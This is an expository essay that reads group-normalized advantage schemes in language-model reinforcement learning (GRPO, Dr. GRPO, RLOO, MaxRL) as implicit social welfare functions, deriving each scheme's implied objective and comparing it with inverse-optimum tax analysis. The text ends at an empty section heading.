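# The Distributive Judgments Implicit in Group-Normalized Advantage Schemes

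## Group-based training and the language of social welfare

A group-normalized advantage scheme converts scores into training signals in reinforcement learning, where a large language model learns from scores on its own answers. The training program has the model answer the same prompt several times, scores the answers, and rescales each score against the rest of the group. Researchers usually justify the rescaling as a way to make training less noisy. Because all the prompts share one model, the rescaling also determines how much an improvement on one prompt counts against an improvement on another. Welfare economics has studied similar trade-offs between people for more than a century, and it supplies most of the vocabulary for describing them.

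### One training step

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce most reinforcement learning for language models to a loop in which the model answers a selection of prompts, an outside source labels the answers good or bad, and the model is adjusted accordingly.

Take a single prompt $x$, say a maths problem. The model amounts to a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over possible answers $y$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The program draws $G$ answers from this distribution, and these form the group. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For maths the checker may compare the final answer with a known one, and for code it may run tests. From the $G$ rewards the program computes an advantage $A_i$ for each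 answer, a signed number, and then it moves the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y_i$ more likely, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

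This procedure is meant to raise the pass rate $p$, the probability that one sampled answer to the prompt is correct. The policy-gradient identity links the update to the pass rate. If we subtract some constant from each sampled answer's reward, multiply the difference by the direction that makes that answer more likely, and average over many samples, we get the direction in which the pass rate increases fastest.

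$$\nabla_\theta\, p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The constant $b$ is the baseline, which is used to reduce noise. It can be any number that does not depend on the answer being scored, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so an equal push on every answer cancels out on average. With $b = 0$ only correct answers move the model, whereas a baseline near the pass rate lets wrong answers contribute too, and estimates from a small group then usually vary less.

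*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, this equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. (Outside pass@k and its formula, $k$ will mean the number of correct answers in a group.) A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has a pass@8 of about 0.34 and a pass@64 of about 0.96, so training usually finds no correct answer with eight samples but nearly always finds at least one with 64.

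### Three formulas for the advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It used the group's average reward as the baseline, which removed the need for the second large network that the standard method of the time trained to predict rewards. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In 2026 it appears in work on the game of Go, in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), and on maths models that call external tools, in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call it the "workhorse" of current reasoning training, a plausible impression that is not based on a count.

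The original set-up differed a little from the one above. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, whereas Bay and Yearick give 8 or 16 as the usual number, and it scored them with a learned reward model instead of a right-or-wrong checker. Binary rewards make the arithmetic much simpler, and they are common in maths and code.

Suppose a group of eight contains three correct answers. The mean reward $\bar r$ is $k/G = 3/8 = 0.375$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G = \sqrt{15}/8$, about 0.484. Three schemes then assign these advantages:

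| Scheme | Advantage of answer $i$ | Each of the 3 correct | Each of the 5 incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | $r_i - \bar r$ | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Standard-deviation (GRPO) | $(r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$ | +1.291 | −0.775 |
| Mean-divided (MaxRL) | $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$ | +1.667 | −1.000 |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is named after an older algorithm, REINFORCE. It compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven, so a correct answer here gets $1 - 2/7$, or about 0.714. This is $8/7$ times the 0.625 in the table. The values for incorrect answers differ by the same factor, so adjusting the learning rate can cancel it. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. MaxRL is the method of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the change from standard practice as a single line of code.

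Within the group, the three schemes give the same relative advantages. In every row, the advantages sum to zero, and a correct answer is pushed up five units for every three units an incorrect one is pushed down. The second row is the first multiplied by 2.07, and the third is the first multiplied by 2.67. If these multipliers were the same for every prompt, a change in the learning rate would cancel them. But they vary between prompts. For a group with one correct answer in eight, the standard-deviation scheme multiplies the mean-centred advantages by 3.02, and the mean-divided scheme multiplies them by 8. The distributive difference between the schemes is therefore in how strongly they push on one prompt relative to another.

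When all eight answers get the same reward, every numerator is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing, whichever row applies. Working GRPO code also has other components besides the advantage, chiefly a cap on how far one batch may move the model and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Bay and Yearick set both aside because, they argue, neither affects the expected advantage at the first update after sampling. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling anyway.

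The program also has access only to $k/G$, not $p$. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2 will produce three correct answers in eight about 15% of the time.

### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function ranks outcomes using a list of numbers, one for each individual's level of well-being. The simplest, the utilitarian sum, adds these numbers, so two outcomes with the same total rank equally no matter how well-being is distributed.

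The philosopher Derek Parfit took an example from Thomas Nagel, about where a family should move, and made it the standard illustration of what adding up well-being leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives his numbers. If the family moves to the city, a healthy child would have a well-being of 20 and a seriously ill child would have 10, because treatment is nearby. If the family moves to a suburb, the healthy child would have 25 and the ill child 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30, but many people still feel some pull towards the city.

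Prioritarianism is the view that gains to the worse off matter more. It adds up $g(w)$ instead of $w$, where $w$ is a person's well-being and $g$ is an increasing function that flattens as $w$ grows. The ranking can depend on the choice of $g$. If $g$ is the square root, the suburb still ranks higher (8.00 to 7.63), and with the logarithm it does so narrowly. With $g(w) = -1/w$, which flattens faster, the city ranks higher. The faster $g$ flattens, the more inequality-averse the rule is said to be. The example shows that a rule can be fairly inequality-averse and still favor the better-off child.

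Maximin lies at the far end and gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. It favors the city because the worst-off child would have 10 there and 9 in the suburb, and it would do so even if the healthy child stood to gain 1,000 from the suburb. Economists adopted maximin partly under the influence of the philosopher John Rawls, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Maximin is a blunt rule, though, and ranks the distributions (1, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 6) equally because the worst-off person has 1 in both. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, and so on up the list.

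Judging small changes requires only the function's slope. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, define a person's marginal welfare weight as the value society places on giving that person one more dollar. One can judge a small tax reform by multiplying each person's gain or loss by their weight and adding the results. Only relative weights matter, because doubling all of them doesn't change which reforms count as improvements. Weights can also apply to well-being instead of dollars, in which case the weight under a prioritarian sum is the derivative $g'(w)$. Adler and Norheim use two people, Andre and Beatrice, and ask which of them should get a fixed increment of well-being when Andre is worse off. If Andre's well-being is 10 and Beatrice's is 20, the utilitarian sum weights them equally. The logarithm gives Andre twice Beatrice's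 weight, $-1/w$ gives him four times as much, and maximin gives him all of it.

Weights of this kind suit training rather well because training is a long series of small updates. Saez and Stantcheva also start from the weights, without deriving them from an overall welfare function. They accept that their method can therefore be used to tell whether a small reform is an improvement, but not to rank two distant tax systems that are each locally optimal. Similarly, an engineer who writes down an advantage formula fixes how each step trades prompts off against one another, but may not have specified an overall objective for training.

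The last term, the Pigou–Dalton principle, is a test for welfare functions. Under this principle, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not lower welfare if it keeps the total the same and leaves the two in the same order. If one person has 10 and another has 2, moving 3 units across leaves them with 7 and 5. The sum stays at 12, so the utilitarian function passes. The sum of square roots rises from 4.58 to 4.88 and maximin rises from 2 to 5, so both of these pass too. A sum of squares would fall from 104 to 74 and fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prioritarianism gives a stricter version, in which the transfer must count as an improvement, and the utilitarian sum does not meet it.

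A rule that adds up a function of each person's well-being satisfies the principle if the marginal weight never increases as a person becomes better off. It satisfies the strict version if the weight always decreases.

### Prompts in the place of people

The analogy treats each prompt as an individual and its pass rate as that individual's well-being. A training scheme then corresponds to a welfare function of the form

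$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} h(p_x)$$

over $N$ prompts, with marginal weight $w(p) = h'(p)$. Davis and Recht show that the choice of advantage formula determines $h$. If $h(p) = p$, then $W$ is average accuracy, the counterpart of the utilitarian sum.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, come close to this reading. They consider ordinary classifiers, which predict a label for each person in a population, and point out that maximizing average accuracy is the same as maximizing a welfare function in which every person gets equal weight and cares only about receiving a correct prediction. They argue that equal weighting is a position on distribution, even though it looks neutral. They also point out that correct predictions are scarce, because a model of limited capacity cannot be right about everyone, so choosing a model amounts to choosing who gets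 them. Economists already infer welfare weights from systems that nobody designed around such weights. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, estimates the weights that would make the existing American tax schedule the best one available, whatever its designers intended.

In training, a Pigou–Dalton transfer would lower one prompt's pass rate from 0.9 to 0.8 and raise another's from 0.1 to 0.2. No training program transfers success directly between prompts, but the comparison is still useful. Each update has a limited size and the prompts share the same parameters, so a scheme must in effect set how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another. Pass rates are also easier to compare than well-being because they all lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, while economists have argued for decades over whether one person's well-being can be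 compared with another's.

A curved $h$ does not necessarily reflect a concern for equality or priority, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative economics notes that a plain utilitarian will favour equal incomes if each extra dollar does a person less good than the last. That preference comes from a fact about money, not from an aversion to unequal well-being. Similarly, if raising the success rate on a prompt from 10% to 20% helps the person asking more than raising it from 80% to 90%, a utilitarian might put extra weight on hard prompts without giving anyone priority.

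The analogy to social welfare needs testing. A prompt has no interests of its own, so weights on prompts bear on how people are treated only if prompts can stand for the people who send them. And if changing the weights made no difference to the trained model, calling them distributive judgments would be little more than a metaphor.

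## How an advantage formula implies an objective

The three schemes in the opening example each multiply the same mean-centred advantage by a different factor that depends on the prompt's pass rate. We can use that dependence to recover $h$, the function of the pass rate that represents individual welfare. The derivation assumes binary rewards and uses a little calculus.

### From the multiplier to the objective

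Suppose first that the group is so large that the share of correct answers, $k/G$, practically equals $p$. Each scheme then gives an answer with reward $r$ the advantage

$$A = c(p)\,(r - p)$$

where $c(p)$ is 1 for the mean-centred scheme, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the standard-deviation scheme and $1/p$ for the mean-divided scheme. All answers to a prompt share the same $c(p)$, so it comes out of the average over answers. The policy-gradient identity, with $p$ as the baseline, does the rest:

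$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(p)(r-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $h(p)$ is $h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$. The expected update is therefore the gradient of whichever function has $c$ as its derivative, and averaging over prompts gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x c(p_x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_x = \nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x h(p_x), \qquad h' = c$$

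The multiplier is the marginal weight $w(p)$, and its integral is the implied objective. This objective is the average of $p$ for the mean-centred scheme, the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for the standard-deviation scheme, and the average of $\log p$ for the mean-divided scheme. Davis and Recht add that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give something close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

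Whether a change to the model counts as an improvement can depend on which of these functions is used. For example, a change might raise one prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.06 and lower another's from 0.50 to 0.48. The sum of pass rates then falls by 0.01, but the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises by about 0.004 and the sum of logarithms rises by about 0.14.

The average advantage is zero in every group, however good or bad the model is, so it does not reveal the objective. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against using the training loss to monitor progress. The implied objective exists only because the program treats each advantage as a fixed number when computing the update. If the program also differentiated the mean and the standard deviation, the expected update would be zero.

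Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, reach the same correspondence from another direction, and they call $h(p)$ a surrogate reward. Their version also covers updates that push on correct and incorrect answers with different strengths. Write $\nabla_S$ for the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely and $\nabla_F$ for the same average over the incorrect ones. If the update is $\omega_+(p)\nabla_S - \omega_-(p)\nabla_F$, then in large groups

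$$h'(p) = \frac{\omega_+(p)}{p} + \frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}$$

Plain REINFORCE gives incorrect answers no weight, so $\omega_+ = p$ and $\omega_- = 0$, which gives $h' = 1$. The mean-centred scheme has $\omega_+ = \omega_- = p(1-p)$, and the two terms in $h'$ again add up to 1, so both schemes have the same objective despite their different updates.

The baseline in an advantage formula cancels on average, so it does not change the objective. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., Meta, 2026) writes advantages as $c(p)(r-b)$, which separates the coefficient $c(p)$ from the baseline $b$. It lists nine methods, including RLOO and Dr. GRPO, that differ only in $b$ and all optimize average accuracy. In the paper's experiments, the baseline affects the stability of training, but only $c$ changes the rate at which the objective trades one prompt against another.

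An engineer can also change the weights without changing the advantage formula. Drawing a prompt twice as often in training doubles its contribution to the average update. The developers of the model Kimi 1.5 drew prompts with low pass rates more often, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues treat this prioritized sampling as effectively the standard-deviation scheme with an extra factor of $1-p$. The marginal weight becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls as the pass rate $p$ rises.

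### Small groups, and the recipe in reverse

Real groups are small, and the multiplier depends on the sampled $k/G$, which includes the very answer being scored. Davis and Recht handle this exactly. Fix one answer and let $s$ be the number of correct answers among the other $G-1$. With $s$ given, the answer's advantage can take only two values, $A^+_s$ if it is correct and $A^-_s$ if it is not. Subtracting $A^-_s$ from both is a change of baseline, so on average only the gap between them counts. Since $s$ follows a binomial distribution, the marginal weight is

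$$w_G(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\big(A^+_s - A^-_s\big)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

For the mean-centred scheme with eight answers, the gap is $\big(1-\tfrac{s+1}{8}\big)+\tfrac{s}{8} = \tfrac{7}{8}$ for every $s$. The weight is therefore constant, and the objective is average accuracy at any group size.

For the standard-deviation scheme, the gap is 2.65 when none or all of the other seven answers are correct, and about 1.77 when three or four are. The weight is an average of such gaps, so it cannot exceed 2.65, whereas $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. At a pass rate of 0.05, the large-group formula gives 4.59 and the exact sum gives 2.47. GRPO code commonly adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that increasing this constant moves the objective back towards plain accuracy.

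The sum also works backwards. A polynomial that weights a list of numbers by binomial probabilities is a Bernstein polynomial, and such polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. To target a chosen smooth $h$, Davis and Recht set each gap to the desired slope at the corresponding point:

$$A^+_s - A^-_s = h'\!\left(\frac{s}{G-1}\right)$$

As $G$ grows, the implied objective converges to $h$, up to a constant, across the whole interval. For sufficiently smooth $h$, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/G$.

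Suppose the objective is pass@2, so that $h(p) = 1-(1-p)^2$ and $h'(p) = 2(1-p)$. With eight answers, the recipe sets the gap to $2(1-s/7)$. One way to produce this gap is to give each incorrect answer an advantage of zero and each correct answer an advantage of twice the fraction of the other seven that are incorrect. The expected value of $s/7$ is $p$, so the weight is exactly $2(1-p)$ even in this small group. Exact constructions exist for any polynomial $h$ of degree up to $G$, which includes pass@k for every $k$ up to the group size, although higher degrees need different gaps from the simple values above.

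A group of fixed size cannot reproduce $\log p$ near zero, because the logarithm's slope at zero is infinite and a fixed group can only average finite gaps. Davis and Recht get the exact logarithm by letting the group size vary. The program samples until it has a set number of correct answers, then trains on those alone. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 would need about a hundred samples for each correct answer, which may be why training programs use approximations.

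Thrampoulidis and colleagues offer a simpler way to derive an advantage from an objective, using $A = h'(\hat p)(r-\hat p)$ with $\hat p = k/G$. This fits easily into existing GRPO code, but for small groups the expected update generally differs from the gradient of the intended $h$.

### Marginal weight and gradient mass

The marginal weight is the value of a unit of pass rate. It does not determine how hard a prompt pushes on the parameters, because pass rates near 0 or 1 barely respond to a small change in the model. In the notation above,

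$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla_S - \nabla_F)$$

and the expected update is therefore $w(p)\,p(1-p)\,(\nabla_S - \nabla_F)$. The factor in front of the bracket is the gradient mass, a term that Decugis and colleagues use for the push on correct and on incorrect answers. A model with one parameter per prompt, the prompt's log-odds of success, shows where $p(1-p)$ comes from. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 lifts a pass rate of 0.5 by about 0.025 but a pass rate of 0.05 by only about 0.005.

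For large groups, the two quantities come out as follows.

| Scheme | Quantity | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | Marginal weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Gradient mass | 0.048 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| Standard-deviation | Marginal weight | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| | Gradient mass | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Mean-divided | Marginal weight | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| | Gradient mass | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

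Small groups pull the extreme figures in. With eight answers per prompt, the mean-divided weight at 0.05 is about 6, not 20.

The middle rows of the table resolve an apparent contradiction in the literature about the "weight" GRPO gives to different questions. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) states that dividing by the standard deviation up-weights groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) objects that GRPO's weighting "diverges on easy prompts". *DisCO* (2025), however, faults GRPO for putting little emphasis on very hard and very easy questions, and *MCPO* (2026) calls the same pattern "a severe misallocation of the query weight".

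The papers describe different rows. The first two discuss the marginal weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. *DisCO* and *MCPO* factor the update into two parts, a contrast between correct and incorrect answers and the gradient mass that multiplies it, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Bay and Yearick show that this factorization also holds for each group, where one GRPO step on a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions for its correct and incorrect answers.

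Some of the conclusions drawn from these readings are inconsistent with the table, though. *SoftmaxGRPO* says that GRPO over-concentrates "gradient signal" on problems the model already solves reliably. As a statement about gradient mass this is wrong, since a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 gets less than half the mass of a prompt at 0.5, and the mass goes to zero as the pass rate approaches 1. Dividing by the standard deviation does give such prompts a larger share, and it raises the mass of a prompt at 0.95 from 19% to 44% of the mass of a prompt at 0.5. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of gradient mass on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

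*DisCO* makes the opposite mistake when it says that Dr. GRPO, whose mass is $p(1-p)$, mitigates the imbalance between questions. Dr. GRPO's curve is lower and flatter in absolute terms, but a common scale factor only acts like a change in learning rate. By the ratios above, Dr. GRPO gives extreme prompts a smaller relative push than GRPO does. Fontana and colleagues give another reason to look only at ratios. They prove that under AdamW, the optimizer most of these training runs use, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the updates essentially unchanged, provided there is no penalty for drifting from a reference model and the optimizer's stabilizing constant is negligible.

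Equalizing the mass would also favor some pass rates over others. A constant mass requires $w(p) = 1/(p(1-p))$, the slope of the log-odds, which gives gains in pass rate a weight of about 21 at 0.05 and 0.95, but only 4 at 0.5. Giving every prompt equal influence therefore means valuing gains at those extremes about five times as much as gains at 0.5.

The marginal weight is the relevant quantity for distributive questions because it determines how large a loss on one prompt a gain on another can offset. Gradient mass is a better, though rough, guide to where training effort goes. It is comparable across prompts only if $\nabla_S - \nabla_F$ has a similar length for each prompt, and Decugis and colleagues list similar gradient norms among their assumptions.

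### Reading weights off a tax schedule

Public finance has a similar procedure, called the inverse-optimum method, which finds the welfare function that would make a given tax schedule optimal. This reverses the usual theory of optimal taxation, which derives the best schedule from a welfare function. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2008) applies the method to French income taxes and benefits.

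They consider a small tax rise for everyone earning more than some amount $Y$. The rise brings in revenue from all of them, but people earning close to $Y$ keep less of each extra euro and work a little less, which loses some revenue. The state can share out the net gain equally. If the existing schedule is optimal, the welfare gain from sharing out that money must equal the welfare loss to those who pay. Tax data and an estimate of how strongly people respond give the size of the net gain, leaving the welfare weight on people above $Y$ as the only unknown. Repeating the calculation at every income gives the full set of weights.

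Hendren puts the same logic in terms of cost. A one-dollar tax cut for high earners costs the American government about $0.65, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it. An extra dollar of tax credit for low earners costs about $1.15, because some adjust their earnings to get more of the credit. If the government is content with its tax schedule, it must value a dollar given to each group in proportion to what that dollar costs, so the implied weight on the poorest is about 1.77 times the weight on the richest.

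The method therefore depends on an estimate of how people respond to taxes, the distribution of earning ability and, above all, the assumption that the observed schedule is optimal by the standards of whoever set it. Bourguignon and Spadaro found that under some plausible estimates of the response, the French system implied negative weights on the richest taxpayers, as if making them worse off were a social gain. They acknowledge that such results may mean the assumptions are inconsistent. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, found the opposite in the United States from 1987 to 2010, where taxes on high earners were too low to fit the usual view that an extra dollar for them has little social value. They conclude that at least one of three things must be wrong: the assumption that the inferred weights reflect what society values,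 the conventional estimates of how much taxes distort behaviour, or the conventional view of the weights.

Inferring weights from an advantage formula is easier in most respects than inferring them from tax rates. It doesn't require assuming that the trained model is optimal, because the weights come from the update rule rather than the model it produces. The trained model could be poor evidence anyway, since a model able to solve every prompt would maximize all of these objectives. The derivation also doesn't need an estimate of how pass rates respond to training, because that response, $\nabla_\theta p$, is a separate factor in the update. People who argue about gradient mass in effect leave part of the response in the weight. An economist would make the same mistake by reading welfare weights directly from tax rates without correcting for how taxes change behaviour.

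Another difference affects whether a list of weights amounts to an objective at all. Saez and Stantcheva let their weights depend on the tax system itself. They show that one can reverse-engineer a standard welfare function from these weights, but only at the optimum, which one generally has to find first. In the three schemes here, a prompt's weight depends only on its own pass rate, and any such weight integrates to a fixed function $h$ that holds throughout training.

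No single $h$ describes the run when the weights depend on the progress of the whole run, as in the FADE method of Decugis and colleagues. Leaving aside its separate adjustment for failures, FADE multiplies the mean-centred advantage by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\alpha = (1-\hat p)/\hat p$ and $\hat p$ here is a running average of pass rates across prompts. When that average is 0.2, the weight is $(1-p)^3$, which strongly favours hard prompts. At 0.5 the weight is flat. At 0.8 it is $(1-p)^{-0.75}$, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 gets about nine times the weight of one at 0.05. As the average rises during training, the formula shifts from favouring the worst-off prompts to favouring the best-off.

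Besides binary rewards, fresh samples and no cap or drift penalty, the derivation assumes that only correctness determines an answer's advantage. Many GRPO implementations violate this assumption by dividing each answer's contribution by its length. The derivation also assumes that updates follow the gradient, but AdamW rescales each parameter's step separately, so the model increases $W$ along a somewhat different path.

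The comparison with taxation is weakest on intent. Legislators argue openly about how progressive taxes should be, so one can at least debate whether the inferred weights reflect a public judgment. Davis and Recht derive the arcsine objective but say they are not sure why it would be a good choice, and they see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain accuracy. It would therefore be a stretch to call the weights in GRPO anyone's revealed preference. Hendren's interpretation carries over better because it treats inverse-optimum weights as prices, the terms on which the existing tax system can transfer money from one person to another, and these exist whether or not anyone endorses them.

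## Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

The mean-centred scheme gives a unit of pass rate the same weight on every prompt. In the example with eight answers, RLOO's advantages were 8/7 times those of Dr. GRPO, and a similar constant ratio holds for every group size. Let $b_i$ be RLOO's baseline, the average of the other $G-1$ rewards. The group's rewards add up to $G\bar r$, and they also add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$. Setting the two sums equal gives

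$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

The policy-gradient identity requires a baseline that does not depend on the answer being scored, but Dr. GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which includes that answer's own reward. This equation shows that, as Bay and Yearick point out, the only effect is a constant factor that is the same for every prompt.

### The utilitarian sum and where the effort goes

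Both methods therefore optimize the average pass rate, which corresponds to the utilitarian sum. Raising one prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.10 is worth as much as raising another's from 0.90 to 0.95. A change that lowers the hardest prompt's pass rate by 0.05 and raises the easiest prompt's by 0.06 counts as an improvement.

Training effort is much less even than the weights. For a group with $k$ correct answers, the mean-centred update is

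$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\big(\hat\nabla_S - \hat\nabla_F\big)$$

where $\hat\nabla_S$ is the average direction that makes the group's correct answers more likely and $\hat\nabla_F$ is the same average for its incorrect answers. The product $k(G-k)$ is the number of ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The update works by contrasting the two kinds of answer, so a group with more such pairs pushes harder. Four correct answers out of eight make 16 pairs, and one correct answer makes 7. Over many groups, the fraction averages out in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 gets only 36% of the push that a prompt at 0.5 gets.

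A given parameter change also moves pass rates near 0.5 the most, which compounds the effect of their larger steps. Suppose again that each prompt has one parameter of its own, its log-odds of success. A step proportional to $p(1-p)$ then raises the pass rate by an amount proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, so the prompt at 0.1 gains about 13% as much per step as the prompt at 0.5. Decugis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on software-engineering problems. Dr. GRPO raised accuracy by turning middling pass rates into high ones, while the mean-divided scheme concentrated on harder problems.

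A utilitarian planner with a fixed budget would behave in much the same way. The planner spends money where it adds the most well-being, so if the worst-off people gain little from each dollar, they get few dollars. Similarly, the concentration of effort near a pass rate of 0.5 follows from the equal weights and the fact that some pass rates are easier to move than others.

### One factor of the standard deviation

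*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made GRPO widely known, gives the advantage as the mean-centred reward divided by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each incorrect answer has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. There are $k$ of the former and $G-k$ of the latter, so the update for the whole group is

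$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\hat\nabla_S - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\hat\nabla_F\right] = \sigma\,\big(\hat\nabla_S - \hat\nabla_F\big)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves an update proportional to $\sigma$ because the fraction in the mean-centred update, $k(G-k)/G^2$, is already $\sigma^2$, and the division cancels only one factor of $\sigma$. The update now grows with the square root of the number of correct–incorrect pairs. A group with one correct answer in eight produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group does, up from 44% without the division.

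The identity holds exactly for any single group with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, however many parameters the model has.

The arcsine objective is the integral of the large-group marginal weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. To work it out, write $p = \sin^2\varphi$. Then $\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ and $dp = 2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi\,d\varphi$, so

$$h(p) = \int \frac{dp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \int 2\,d\varphi = 2\varphi = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

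The function rises from 0 for a prompt that the model never solves to $\pi$ for one that it always solves.

Statisticians use this function, the arcsine transformation, to compare proportions. A pass rate $p$ estimated from $G$ answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards 0 and 1. After the transformation, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ at every pass rate except those very close to 0 and 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues therefore interpret GRPO as maximizing a variance-stabilized version of the pass rate.

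The transformation thus weights a gain by how easy it would be to detect. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.20 to the objective, while going from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.19, because smaller changes are detectable where there is less noise. The marginal weight is 4.6 at 0.95 and 2 at 0.50, which implies that a gain at 0.95 is worth more than twice as much as the same gain at 0.50. Ease of detection is useful for comparing two proportions, but it is no reason to think the gain is worth that much more to anyone.

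### How much of the push moves on real problems

The effect of the division depends on how many prompts have pass rates near 0% or 100%. For Big-Math, Bay and Yearick used solve rates from 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B and treated them as the pass rates of a model in training. They found that, for large groups, the division raises the share of gradient mass from 13.9% to 24.7% for problems with solve rates under 10% or over 90%, and lowers it from 22.8% to 17.5% for problems between 40% and 60%.

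The 24.7% figure combines hard and easy problems, so we can't tell from it how much of the extra push goes to each. About 7.2% of the problems have a solve rate of 100% and 4.0% have a solve rate of zero, but these problems get no push under either scheme.

The shift is much milder in small groups. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, with starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math and eight answers per group. The extreme prompts received 14.3% of the gradient mass without dividing by the standard deviation and 17.0% with it.

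The shift is smaller because a small group loses a larger share of its push when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. At a pass rate of 0.05, a group of eight produces on average 54% of the push that the large-group formula predicts, partly because about two thirds of such groups contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing. At a pass rate of 0.5, it produces 93%. A prompt at 0.05 therefore gets about 25% of the push of a prompt at 0.5, which is closer to the 19% under the mean-centred scheme than to the 44% in the large-group limit.

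Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group push takes 11 answers per question at a pass rate of 0.5 and 69 at a pass rate of 0.05. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64, close to the second figure, but the more usual 8 or 16 is far below it. Reducing the group from 64 to 8 to save computing time therefore also moves GRPO most of the way back towards the utilitarian sum. Group size has no such effect in the mean-centred scheme.

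In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. This gap is weak evidence that GRPO gives priority to the worst off, because every simulated prompt has its own parameter, so raising one prompt's pass rate never lowers another's. Some of the gap may also reflect faster training overall, since at the same learning rate GRPO's steps are at least twice as large for every mixed group ($\sigma$ is never more than one half).

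### The charge of difficulty bias

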